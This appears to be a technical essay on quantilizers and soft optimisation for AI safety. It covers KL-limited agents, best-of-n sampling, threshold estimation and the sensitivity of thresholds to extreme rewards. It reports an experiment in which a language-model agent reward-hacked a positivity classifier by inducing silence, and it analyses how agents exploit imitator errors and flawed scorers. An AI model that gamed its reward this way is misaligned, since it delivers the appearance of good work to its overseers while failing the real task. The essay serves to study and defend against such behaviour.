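Designers who have already fixed the proxy reward and q can check far fewer draws. They still generate 3 million, but they only need to examine the top 1 per cent, because the agent never takes the others. If those 30,000 draws contain no disaster, the chance of disaster for an agent that picks from them is at most 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. This is practical when a model can produce draws with little compute and people can judge them without carrying them out. However, it loses the main advantage of the original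 limit, which holds for any proxy reward, and evaluators must repeat the check whenever they change the proxy or q.

Both methods assume the draws come from the kind of situation the agent will face. They also limit the probability of a disaster but not its size. An action with a base probability of one in ten million that does a billion units of harm adds 100 to k, and 3 million draws would probably not include it.

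### When the base distribution is learned

A model's errors matter most in new situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for agents with a limit on their KL divergence from a model that imitates trusted people. Developers often use such a limit when they train language models on a reward.

Training an imitator makes it give reasonable probability to what people do, but doesn't stop it from giving some probability to things they would never do. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the model gives it a probability of 0.005. The model still predicts people's behaviour almost perfectly, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks this action first takes it half the time. That is only 100 times the probability the model gives the action, but because people never take it, the ratio relative to them is infinite.

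Cohen and colleagues argue that even a careful imitator must make errors like this. In a new situation, it has too little evidence to rule out behaviour that its demonstrators would avoid, so it gives that behaviour some probability, which a reward-seeking agent can amplify. They formalise this with an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable model of the demonstrators, with more for those with shorter programs.

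The proof uses an event that has never happened before, such as the first day of a new decade. For each of the imitator's models, there is another that makes identical predictions until the event and afterwards predicts actions that are nearly optimal for the agent's reward. The second model's program is longer by Δ bits, which is enough to describe the reward, the event, one further number and a search for a good policy. Since the event has never happened, no past observation distinguishes the two models, and the second model's weight remains at least 2^−Δ times the first's. An agent can therefore switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking after the event with a KL divergence from the imitator of roughly Δ bits, however safely the demonstrators behaved.

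More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that would be unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also trained a language model to see whether agents exploit imitators in practice. The base model, Mixtral-8x7B, played a student in a conversation, and an agent that started from the same model played the teacher. A classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. They limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation to either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

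With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a reliable way to score. The agent used much of its allowance at the beginning to establish the silence. Continuing it then used little KL because the original model assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the agents' in 89 per cent of comparisons for 20 nats and 85 per cent for 10.

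A KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to making something about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model. The experiment supports their claim that agents amplify simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out. They acknowledge that it doesn't test whether nearly optimal behaviour is simple, and that the ideal imitator in the theorem is unrealistic.

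They describe quantilization as closely related but did not test it. Their proof extends to a cap on the probability ratio, because the policy it constructs never makes a sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does. A quantilizer over whole sequences could therefore follow such a policy all the time if q were at most 2^−Δ. At q = 0.01, Δ could be at most 6.6 bits, and a program that searches for good policies surely takes more than that.

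A cap on the ratio is also stricter than a KL limit of the same size. Suppose the imitator gives a dangerous policy a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 follows that policy at most one time in 10,000. This quantilizer's KL divergence from the imitator is at most 6.6 bits, but an agent limited only to that divergence could follow the dangerous policy 38 per cent of the time.

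But neither restriction corrects the imitator's errors. Taylor's proof still holds for a learned base distribution, provided that k is the expected cost of the model's actions and not a value measured on people. If people cause a disaster with probability p and the model gives disasters probability p + e, the quantilizer's chance of disaster can be as high as (p + e)/q. With p at one in a million and q = 0.01, an error of e = 0.001 raises this limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10.

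If we knew that the model never exaggerated an action's probability by more than some factor r, the limit would be rp/q. Such a bound is difficult to get for continuous actions. *SPoRt* (2025), which limits the ratio between a task policy and a base policy, shows that if both are normal distributions, the ratio has a finite maximum when the task policy has the smaller spread in every dimension. In imitation, the model takes the place of the task policy and people take the place of the base policy. An imitator that is unsure what people would do usually has the larger spread, and then no such r exists. If its standard deviation is just 10 per cent too large, it exaggerates the probability of an action ten standard deviations from the average by a factor of more than 5,000.

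Cohen and colleagues recommend a *pessimistic* imitator instead, which considers every model of the demonstrators that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is among them, which it is with high probability, the imitator never overstates how likely the demonstrators are to take an action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

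This would work for quantilizers too. If the agent's probability for an action is at most 1/q times the pessimistic imitator's, it is also at most 1/q times the demonstrators'. The agent would need help only when the imitator's probabilities added up to less than q. At q = 0.05, the agent could still act on its own even if the plausible models disagreed about most of what the demonstrators would do. Over a long sequence of actions, though, the total probability that the models agree on shrinks at every step.

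The pessimistic imitator is so far only a theoretical design. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation to it. When catastrophes are possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a collection of trained models unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every important possibility.

### Building successors

A quantilizer can also build another agent or modify itself. According to *Embedded Agency*, it has no special reason to make the new agent a quantilizer.

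The cap of 1/q gives good protection only if the people behind the base distribution rarely build powerful optimisers. People making coffee almost never do, but AI engineers may do so as part of their job. The harm attributed to building an optimiser has to include any harm the optimiser later causes. Evaluators who looked only at the training run could set k far too low.

A quantilizing successor may also be unsafe. If it takes its base distribution from the first agent's behaviour and uses the same q, it can make an action up to 1/q² times as likely as it was in the original human distribution.

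### Recursive quantilization

Designers who don't know which base distribution is safe could have a machine search for one, but the search might exploit errors in its measure of safety. Abram Demski proposed quantilizing this search as well. That requires a base distribution over possible base distributions, which designers would still have to find.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) deals with this regress by using a single kind of object for every level, a question-answering system. Someone can ask such a system an ordinary question, but can also ask it for a safe distribution over question-answering systems or for a way to score them. The process runs as follows:

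1. People supply an initial safe distribution over systems and an initial way to score them.
2. A quantilizer selects from that distribution, which produces a new distribution over better systems.
3. Two systems drawn independently from the new distribution supply the next safe distribution and the next scoring method.
4. The process repeats until another round makes no difference.

No system scores itself, so another one can spot its mistakes. Human feedback always determines the first round. The scoring method applies it literally in that round, but later systems can interpret it more intelligently. In practice, a learned approximation that takes less compute would have to replace the full distribution after each round.

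By the end of the post, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point, partly because the upper bound on risk grows with every round. If the initial distribution has a one in 100 million chance of catastrophe and q is 0.1, the bound reaches 1 after eight rounds. But each round might also get better at detecting catastrophes, and the risk per round might then shrink fast enough to keep the total risk small. If the risk started at one in ten million and halved each round, the total would never exceed two in ten million. Demski didn't know how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

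Random choices could also make the process go wrong. A poor scoring method selects poor systems, which then supply the scoring methods and safe distributions for later rounds, and nothing necessarily corrects the error. Demski adds that for every system that fits the human feedback well and leads towards the designers' values, there may be many that fit it less well but lead just as consistently towards different values. Such systems could make up more of the safe distribution than the fraction q that the agent needs to keep. The limit on risk would then exceed 1, as it does for the robot with random motor commands.

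The process also requires people to make judgments they have little experience with, which was the most prominent concern when Demski first described the idea in 2018. At the lowest level, people judge plans. One level up, they judge whether a distribution contains only plans that are scored correctly, and at the next level they judge distributions over such distributions. To judge a distribution, they would have to look at representative examples and check that the code behind it was not pursuing some goal of its own. Demski thought people could not give useful feedback at the higher levels without a massive advance in tools for understanding AI systems.

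## Estimating the threshold from samples

The hundred plans could all be listed and ranked, but a language model has too many possible answers for that, so an agent that uses one can't look up the score at the edge of the top 1 per cent. It has to draw n actions from the base distribution, score them, and use the j-th highest score as an estimate of the threshold M. With n = 1,000 and j = 10, the intended kept fraction is j/n, or 1 per cent.

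The agent can continue in two ways. In *pool sampling*, it picks at random among the j highest-scoring actions it has drawn. In *threshold sampling*, it remembers only the j-th highest score and draws new actions until one scores at least that high. The two methods give different limits on expected cost. The limits below are new derivations, not published theorems.

### Picking from the pool

Once the agent has its n draws, it acts as an exact quantilizer whose base distribution is the pool. Each draw has a base probability of 1/n, and the agent takes each of the top j with probability 1/j. By Taylor's proof, the expected cost of its choice is at most n/j times the average cost of the pool. Some pools are worse than others, but every draw comes from the base distribution, so a pool's average cost is in expectation just E_P[c]. Therefore

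E_Q[c] ≤ (n/j) × E_P[c] ≤ nk/j

If action a has a cost of 1 and all other actions have a cost of zero, this bound becomes a cap on the probability ratio, Q(a) ≤ (n/j)P(a). A quantilizer that uses M itself, with q = j/n, has the same cap. The cap holds for any reward distribution and any pool size, however far the j-th highest score is from M.

Suppose one base action in a million is a disaster, and disasters always rank at the top. A pool of 1,000 actions has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one, and when it does, the agent picks the disaster one time in ten. The agent's overall chance of disaster is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the base probability, as the cap allows.

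The proof assumes very little about the scores, which can be noisy or come from a judge who ranks the whole pool by comparing the draws with one another. The draws don't need to be independent, as long as each one, taken alone, follows the base distribution.

The agent must not remove duplicates. Suppose one in a thousand actions drawn from the base distribution is a disaster and the rest are the same harmless action. A pool of 1,000 samples contains the disaster 63 per cent of the time. Removing duplicates shrinks such a pool to two actions, and the agent then picks the disaster half the time. Overall, this makes the disaster 316 times as likely as under the base distribution, when the cap should be 100 times.

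The limit is also an average over pools, so the agent should draw a new pool for each choice. If it reuses one pool for a thousand choices, the expected number of disasters is the same, but most pools produce none and one pool in a thousand produces about a hundred.

What the agent loses by estimating M is reward. Let an action's position v be the share of the base distribution that ranks above it. A draw at position v makes the top j only if at most j − 1 of the other n − 1 draws rank above it, so for continuous rewards its probability ratio is

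(n/j) × P(Binomial(n − 1, v) ≤ j − 1)

| Position v | Ratio, pool sampling (n = 1,000, j = 10) | Ratio, exact quantilizer (q = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 97 | 100 |
| 1% | 46 | At the edge |
| 1.5% | 7 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0 |

The cutoff varies from pool to pool, so pool sampling gives some probability to actions just below the exact quantilizer's cutoff. The average position of the chosen action is (j + 1)/(2(n + 1)), or 0.55 per cent from the top, compared with 0.5 per cent for the exact quantilizer. Taylor's optimality theorem implies that pool sampling can't have a higher expected reward than the exact quantilizer, because it is subject to the same cap.

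### Drawing again above an estimated threshold

Pool sampling needs n new draws for every choice, while threshold sampling needs n draws once to set the threshold and then far fewer for each choice. After that, it acts as the fixed-threshold agent, which *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls *rewind-and-repeat*. If a base action reaches the threshold with probability w, the agent needs 1/w draws on average.

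This second stage is a form of rejection sampling, which generates one distribution by discarding some draws from another. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives the classical rule that if the probability ratio never exceeds some cap, and each draw is accepted with probability equal to its ratio divided by the cap, the accepted draws follow the intended distribution exactly. For a quantilizer, the cap is 1/q. The agent always accepts an action above M, never accepts one below it, and accepts one at M only part of the time (half the time for plan 95 when q is 0.055). The method would be exact if the agent knew M, so all of the error comes from estimating M.

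To see how large that error is, replace each action by its position v. For continuous rewards, v is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. The true kept fraction F is the share of the base distribution above the j-th highest score, so it is the j-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. Its distribution is Beta(j, n − j + 1), with a density proportional to

f^(j−1) × (1 − f)^(n−j)

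The shape of the reward distribution doesn't affect this. With n = 1,000 and j = 10, F averages almost exactly 1 per cent and has a 95 per cent chance of lying between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent.

The shape of the reward distribution affects how far the estimated threshold is from the true one in units of reward. If rewards are normal, the true threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate usually falls between 2.1 and 2.6. For Pareto rewards with exponent 2, the true threshold is 10, and the estimate usually falls between 7.6 and 14.4.

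Given F, the cap on the probability ratio is 1/F. Errors in the two directions don't cancel, because a kept fraction of 0.5 per cent raises the cap from 100 to 200, while 1.7 per cent lowers it only to about 59. Dividing the Beta density by f reduces the exponent of f by one, and comparing the normalising constants gives

E[1/F] = n/(j − 1)

The limit on expected cost is therefore nk/(j − 1), or 111k here instead of 100k. Designers who want a limit of 100k can set the threshold at the 11th highest of the 1,000 scores.

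| Draws n | Rank j | 95% range of the true kept fraction | Ratio limit, pool sampling | Average ratio limit, threshold sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% | 100 | None |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 100 | 111 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 100 | 101 |

With j = 1, threshold sampling has no limit, because the agent has to match the best of its first n draws, which may have been a fluke that almost no other draw would match. The chance of needing more than m further draws is n/(n + m), the chance that the best of all n + m draws was among the first n. After 100 initial draws, the agent needs more than 100 further draws half the time and more than 9,900 one time in a hundred. The average number of further draws is infinite.

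The relative risk grows slowly as disasters get rarer, though. When n is 100, disasters that fill the top millionth of the base distribution become about 960 times as likely, and those that fill only the top billionth become about 1,650 times as likely. Pool sampling with the same draws keeps both figures at or below 100.

An average over possible thresholds is also less reassuring when the agent uses one threshold for thousands of choices, because an estimate that is too high adds risk to every one of them. Designers can set the threshold lower to leave a margin. With 1,000 draws, setting it at the 16th highest score gives about 95 per cent confidence that the true kept fraction is at least 1 per cent. The fraction falls short only if 16 or more draws land in the top 1 per cent, where ten are expected.

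Ties can make the agent search forever if it accepts only scores above the threshold. With the hundred equally likely plans, at least ten of 1,000 draws are plan 100 about 54 per cent of the time. The threshold is then 100, and no plan scores higher. Accepting scores equal to the threshold avoids this problem and can only enlarge the kept fraction, so the limit of nk/(j − 1) still holds.

### Best-of-n as a sampled quantilizer

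Best-of-n, which takes the highest-scoring of n draws, is pool sampling with j = 1. It therefore makes no action more than n times as likely as under the base distribution, and its expected cost is at most nk. Many developers already use best-of-n because it is simple, and it has the same worst-case limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

Beirami and colleagues give its exact distribution for a finite set of actions with no ties. Write H(a) for the base probability of scoring at or below action a, and H⁻(a) for the probability of scoring strictly below it. The agent picks a if all n draws score at or below a, but not all score strictly below it, so

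Q(a) = H(a)^n − H⁻(a)^n

With the hundred plans and n = 20, the agent chooses plan 100 with probability 1 − 0.99^20, or 0.182, and plan 99 with probability 0.150. It chooses a plan outside the top five 36 per cent of the time. Its average proxy reward is 95.7, compared with 98 for the quantilizer with q = 0.05. If plan 100 is the disaster with a cost of 1,000, the agent's expected cost is 182, compared with 200 for the quantilizer.

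For continuous rewards, let t = 1 − v be an action's *reward rank*, the share of the base distribution that scores below it. The best of n draws has rank density n × t^(n−1), which is also its probability ratio. The ratio approaches n at the very top and falls away smoothly below. Averaging the rank gives n/(n + 1), and averaging the logarithm of the ratio gives the KL divergence:

log n + (n − 1) × E[log t] = log n − (n − 1)/n

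because log t averages −1/n. The quantilizer's ratio is n for every action it might take, so its KL divergence is log n. (Logarithms here are natural.)

| | Best-of-n | Quantilizer, q = 1/n | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on probability ratio | n | n | 100 | 100 |
| KL divergence | log n − (n − 1)/n | log n | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| Average reward rank | n/(n + 1) | 1 − 1/(2n) | 0.990 | 0.995 |
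| Average reward, normal | | | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| Average reward, Pareto | | | 17.7 | 20 |

Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n's *win rate* is at most n/(n + 1). The win rate is its chance of outscoring a fresh draw from the base distribution, with ties counting as half a win. Intuitively, the fresh draw scores highest among the n + 1 draws only one time in n + 1. When ties are negligible, the win rate equals the average rank.

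If designers set the same limit on the probability ratio for both methods, the quantilizer earns more reward than best-of-n, but at the same KL divergence it earns less. Beirami and colleagues likewise find that best-of-n gives a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than sampling until a threshold is met. For example, a quantilizer with best-of-100's divergence of 3.62 keeps the top 2.7 per cent, and its average rank is 0.987, slightly lower than best-of-100's. However, this quantilizer can make an action at most 37 times as likely, compared with 100 times for best-of-100, and this ratio limits expected cost.

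Sampling above a known threshold at w = 0.01 needs 100 draws on average, as many as best-of-100, and reaches a higher average rank. Beirami and colleagues also consider it more effective at raising reward for a given amount of computing. If the agent also has to estimate the threshold, best-of-100 gets most of the quantilizer's reward with little computing and keeps its cost limit.

### How tight the best-of-n formula is

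Researchers had long used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, the probability that best-of-n returns the better answer rises from 1/2 toward 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

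The formula fails when the pool contains many copies of the same answer. If no answer has a probability above δ, the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If δ is one in a hundred million and n = 100, this bound is less than 0.0002. But if the best answer has probability ε and n is much larger than 1/ε, the gap grows roughly as log(nε). In tests with the language model Gemma 9B IT, the formula was already loose when n was about 20 for questions with few likely answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

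Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives another proof of the bound that also covers continuous outputs. He writes the rewards of the n draws as an increasing function of n exponential random variables. The divergence between the distribution of the largest variable and that of a single one is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, and converting the variables into rewards and then into answers cannot increase it. The formula is exact if rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function and no two answers share a reward.

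Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that gives more weight to large probability ratios as its order α increases. His bound is

[1/(α − 1)] × log[n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)]

As α grows, this approaches log n. The Rényi divergence of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so this limit agrees with the cap of n on that ratio from pool sampling. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also treats the KL formula as a bound in a proof about best-of-n.

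A softer version of the method picks among the n draws at random, with weights proportional to e^(βU). At β = 0 it returns an ordinary draw, and as β grows it turns into best-of-n. For rewards between 0 and 1, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, show that its KL divergence is at most

log[n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β))]

The expression inside the logarithm also caps the probability ratio. No draw can have more than 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β)) of the total weight, and multiplying this by n gives the cap, by the same argument as for pool sampling. With n = 100 and β = 2, the expected cost is at most about 7k, compared with 100k for best-of-100. This bound requires the rewards to have a known range, because otherwise one draw with a far higher score could have almost all the weight.

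As β grows, the bound approaches log n, which Aminian and colleagues acknowledge is looser than the best-of-n formula. The bound also ignores how common high-scoring answers are. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) replaces it with log n minus the entropy of the normalised weights, which developers can estimate from the draws. The average of this quantity is never below the true divergence, and it exceeds the divergence that soft best-of-n would approach with unlimited draws by less than log 2. The paper's numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15.

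Phan and colleagues checked this on a set of eight possible outputs, few enough to calculate the true divergence exactly. The divergence was small when the high-scoring outputs were already common and much larger when they were rare. Their estimate followed the true divergence closely in both cases, while the bound from Aminian and colleagues stayed the same. But for ordinary best-of-n with no duplicates, a single draw has all the weight, so the entropy is zero and the estimate is log n. The older formula is tighter in this case by almost 1.

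## How an extreme reward changes the threshold and the choice

Suppose plan 1 of the hundred equally likely plans now scores 1,000,000 instead of 1. With q = 0.05, the agent used to keep plans 96 to 100. It now keeps plans 97 to 100 and plan 1. The lowest score it keeps rises from 96 to 97, and the threshold M, which lies just below the kept scores, rises from 95 to 96. M would also be 96 if plan 1 scored 101 or a trillion, because M depends on how many plans score above a given level, not on how far above it they score.

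The agent's choice changes much more. It never picked plan 1 before, but now it does so with probability 0.2, which raises the average proxy reward of its choices from 98 to about 200,079. If the new score is real, this is a huge improvement, though the agent still picks other plans four times out of five. If the score is a typing error and plan 1 is as poor as before, the average true reward falls from 98 to 79, but someone watching the proxy reward would see only the increase.

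*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples in which one is rotten. A random pick is very likely to be safe. In this example, though, the agent picks from only five actions. If there were a million plans and one had an erroneously high score, the agent would keep 50,000 and pick the bad one with probability 1/50,000. Keeping a fixed fraction limits the influence of an extreme reward but doesn't exclude the action that has it.

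### Other rules for the threshold

Under many other threshold rules, only the extreme plan passes. In the table, the agent picks at random from the plans that pass each rule.

| Rule for the threshold | Threshold before | Plans kept before | Threshold after | Plans kept after | Chance of plan 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 per cent | 95 | 96 to 100 | 96 | 97 to 100, and 1 | 0.2 |
| Fixed at 96 | 96 | 96 to 100 | 96 | 96 to 100, and 1 | 0.17 |
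| Average of the five highest scores | 98 | 98 to 100 | 200,079 | 1 only | 1 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 108 | None | 209,000 | 1 only | 1 |
| 90 per cent of the largest reward | 90 | 90 to 100 | 900,000 | 1 only | 1 |
| Best guarantee, k = 0.15 | 95 | 96 to 100 | 999,985 | 1 only | 1 |

A threshold of the mean plus two standard deviations would keep about the top 2.3 per cent of plans if rewards were normally distributed. The hundred plans' rewards are evenly spaced, so at first no plan reaches the threshold. Giving plan 1 the extreme reward raises the mean to about 10,050 and the standard deviation to about 99,500. Each further point of reward for plan 1 raises the threshold by about 0.21 points, so plan 1 always stays above it and no other plan reaches it.

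Banks face a similar problem when they estimate how much they might lose on their investments. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) compares two common measures using 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives. *Value-at-Risk* is a quantile of the losses, and *expected shortfall* is the average of the losses beyond that quantile. At the 1 per cent level, Value-at-Risk was $8.887 million and expected shortfall was $9.291 million. Adding one more scenario with a loss of $20 million would raise expected shortfall by about 12 per cent, and a larger loss would raise it further. Value-at-Risk could move only as far as a neighbouring loss in the data.

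Cont and colleagues measure this with a *sensitivity function*, the change in an estimate when a tiny share ε of the data moves to a value z, divided by ε. The function is bounded for a quantile, grows in proportion to z for expected shortfall and grows with the square of z for a threshold based on a fitted normal distribution. (The square applies while the extreme value has only a small effect on the standard deviation. Once it dominates, as in the table, the growth is proportional.) For a quantilizer with continuous rewards, their formula says that adding a share ε of extreme rewards raises M by about

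ε(1 − q)/f(M)

where f(M) is the density of rewards at the threshold. With normal rewards, q = 0.05 and one extreme reward in a thousand, M rises by less than 0.01 standard deviations.

Cont and colleagues show that an average of quantiles can also be robust if it leaves out both ends of the distribution. For the hundred plans, plan 1's extreme score raises the average of the second to fifth highest scores only from 97.5 to 98.5. The omitted part has to be larger than one data point's share, or the result is the same as the ordinary tail average. Plan 1 still passes this threshold and can be chosen, because its score is left out only when calculating the average.

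### Why the best-guarantee rule fails here

The rule that picks q for the best guaranteed true reward reacts as badly as the cruder rules. It sets M where the expected excess equals k, and plan 1 alone now contributes an excess of (1,000,000 − M)/100. With k = 0.15, this gives M = 999,985, so q falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and the agent takes plan 1 every time. A score of 115 would have had the same effect, because the rule drops all the other plans once the top plan is k/0.01, or 15 points, ahead of the next one.

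If k is correct, this is the right decision. An action with a base probability of 0.01 can't have a hidden cost above 15, because a larger cost would by itself push the average cost over the base distribution above 0.15. Plan 1's true reward would then be at least 999,985. If the plan is really worth 1, its hidden cost is 999,999 and the average cost is about 10,000. The designers' estimate of k was then too low by a factor of more than 60,000.

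With the correct k of 9,999.99, the rule keeps fourteen plans (plan 1 and plans 88 to 100) and guarantees a true reward of 87.4. The agent gets exactly this on average, which is more than the 79 it gets at q = 0.05. But the designers would need to know k almost perfectly, because at any estimate below 9,999 the rule still takes plan 1 every time.

*When to use quantilization* nearly rules out maximisation whenever k is above zero. As q approaches zero, k/q grows without limit, so the average reward of the kept actions would have to rise faster than 1/q to compensate. That would require the base distribution to have an infinite average reward, which the post calls "really pathological". This argument works for a continuum of actions, but with only a hundred plans, the probability ratio is at most 100 and the possible loss at most 100k, so one high enough score can make maximisation look best.

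A cost budget prevents this because it sets a minimum q that doesn't depend on the rewards. If the designers require q to be at least 0.05, the agent picks plan 1 at most one time in five, however high its score. But if their estimate of k is wrong, the agent's expected cost can still be far over budget. Designers who see an extreme score should therefore check k before they let the agent become more selective.

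### How many extreme rewards it takes

The threshold stays stable only while extreme rewards are rare. Suppose q is still 0.05 and more of the hundred plans change to score 1,000,000, starting from the bottom of the list. With four such plans, M is 99. With five, M is 100, and every plan the agent keeps is extreme. With six, M is 1,000,000. Anyone who controls slightly more than a share q of the rewards can therefore raise the threshold as high as they like.

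For continuous rewards, the calculation by Cont and colleagues gives the threshold at every stage before this. If a share ε of the base distribution has extreme rewards, M is the level that a fraction

(q − ε)/(1 − ε)

of the ordinary actions exceed. The table applies this to normally distributed ordinary rewards, with M in standard deviations above their mean.

| Share with extreme rewards | M, q = 0.05 | Chance of an extreme choice, q = 0.05 | M, q = 0.01 | Chance of an extreme choice, q = 0.01 |
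|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.65 | 0.02 | 2.37 | 0.1 |
| 0.5% | 1.69 | 0.1 | 2.57 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1.75 | 0.2 | No limit | 1 |
| 4% | 2.31 | 0.8 | No limit | 1 |
| 5% | No limit | 1 | No limit | 1 |

Extreme rewards affect an agent more easily when q is smaller. If one base action in a hundred has an extreme reward, the agent with q = 0.01 chooses only extreme actions, while the threshold of the agent with q = 0.05 has hardly moved. An agent's choices also deteriorate long before its threshold does, so a steady threshold doesn't show that the agent is behaving normally. When 4 per cent of base actions have an extreme reward, the threshold M for q = 0.05 is still an ordinary score of 2.31, but four in five of the agent's choices are extreme.

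Errors in a scoring program often affect many actions at once. Suppose a bug gives the maximum score to any answer containing a certain word. If one answer in a thousand contains the word, the quantilizer with q = 0.05 gives such an answer one time in fifty. If 6 per cent of answers contain the word, every answer the quantilizer gives contains it.

When the agent estimates M from a sample, extreme rewards have to be rare in that sample too, because the threshold, the j-th highest of n scores, can be arbitrarily high once j of them are extreme. Suppose one base action in a thousand has an extreme reward and the intended q is 0.01. With n = 100 and j = 1, there is a 9.5 per cent chance that the sample contains an extreme reward, which then becomes the threshold. An agent that keeps drawing until it reaches this threshold takes only extreme actions. With n = 1,000 and j = 10, which aims at the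 same fraction, the chance of an extreme threshold falls to about one in ten million.

A quantile can also be unstable without any extreme rewards. Cont and colleagues prove that an estimated quantile is robust where the true quantile is unique, but the true quantile is not unique if there is a gap in the rewards at exactly that point. For a similar reason, *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (2025) needs a *margin condition* to prove how quickly its learning algorithm improves. This condition requires the distribution of rewards to be reasonably regular near the quantile.

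The earlier example has such a gap at q = 0.1, with 900 ordinary plans at 50 points, 99 skilled plans at 80 and one exploit at 100. In a sample of 1,000 draws, the 100th highest score is 80 about half the time and 50 otherwise. If the threshold is 50 and the agent accepts scores equal to it, every plan passes and the agent just imitates. Using the 80th highest score instead gives a threshold of 80 about 98 per cent of the time.

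### A running estimate

An agent that receives rewards one at a time can update its threshold without storing them. Let T be the current estimate and η a small step size. After each new draw from the base distribution, the agent changes T as follows:

- If the reward is above T, T rises by η(1 − q).
- Otherwise, T falls by ηq.

The expected change in T is η[P(U > T) − q], so T tends to rise when more than a fraction q of the rewards exceed it and to fall when fewer do. It therefore settles near the true threshold. Everitt and colleagues left open how an agent could adapt its threshold as it goes, and this is one possible answer.

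With η = 1 and q = 0.05, a reward above T raises T by 0.95, whether the reward is 97 or 1,000,000. Nineteen rewards below T then return it to its previous value. An agent that set its threshold at 90 per cent of the largest reward seen so far would never recover from an erroneous reward of 1,000,000, because its threshold could only go up.

Repeated extreme rewards can still raise T step by step. Suppose a fault makes 100 draws in a row score 1,000,000 when T is 95. T rises to 190, above any ordinary plan's score. After the fault ends, T takes 1,800 ordinary draws to fall back to 100, and until then only an extreme reward can pass. If faulty scores instead keep making up more than a share q of the draws, T keeps rising until it reaches them.

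The agent must update T using fresh draws from the base distribution, not the actions it chooses. Every chosen action scores above T, so updating on those actions would keep raising T until no action could reach it. A small step size η limits the damage from a burst of errors, but T then takes longer to reach the right threshold initially and to adjust if ordinary rewards really change.

*Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016) uses a related method, with steps that shrink over time. It ranks the possible final outcomes of a task, and θ is a position in that ranking. At step n, the algorithm estimates the best achievable chance of an outcome ranked at θ or better. It raises θ by 1/n if this chance meets a target and lowers it by 1/n if it doesn't. The agent also learns a policy for reaching θ, at a faster learning rate so that θ changes little while the policy adapts.

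In a test on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, a player can leave with the money won so far or risk most of it on another question. With a target of 0.7, θ settled near position 4, and the estimated chance of reaching θ approached 0.7 over runs of one million and ten million learning steps. θ moves along a ranking, so multiplying the top prize by a thousand would change nothing. The updates to θ shrink over time, so late errors have almost no effect, but θ also responds slowly to real changes. After a million learning steps, the next million can move it by at most 0.7 positions.

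### Luck

So far, each plan has had one fixed score. When an action's result is uncertain, the agent can rank actions by the reward each happened to produce or by its expected reward, and extreme rewards affect these two rankings differently.

Ranking games by realised reward favours lucky ones. Carey ranked recorded games by their total proxy reward, so a lucky game counted as much as a skilful one with the same total. Suppose that a game's score is skill plus luck, both normally distributed, and that luck has three times the standard deviation of skill. The top 1 per cent of games would then average about 8.4 standard deviations of skill above the mean score, but only 0.84 of that would come from skill. If the designers could rank players by their average score over nine games, the top 1 per cent would have 1.88 standard deviations more skill than average. Without luck, the figure would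 be 2.67.

Like other noise in the scores, luck lowers the reward but doesn't weaken the limit on harm from a single choice, as long as an action's harm doesn't depend on whether its record was lucky.

The agent in *Scalable Soft Optimization* ranks complete runs by their realised return, because ranking whole policies by expected utility seems infeasible for an agent that has to work out its actions one at a time. As in the earlier example, it gambles when a safe action falls short of the threshold. If the safe action already reaches the threshold, the agent favours it, because gambling can only add a risk of falling short.

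### Rare jackpots

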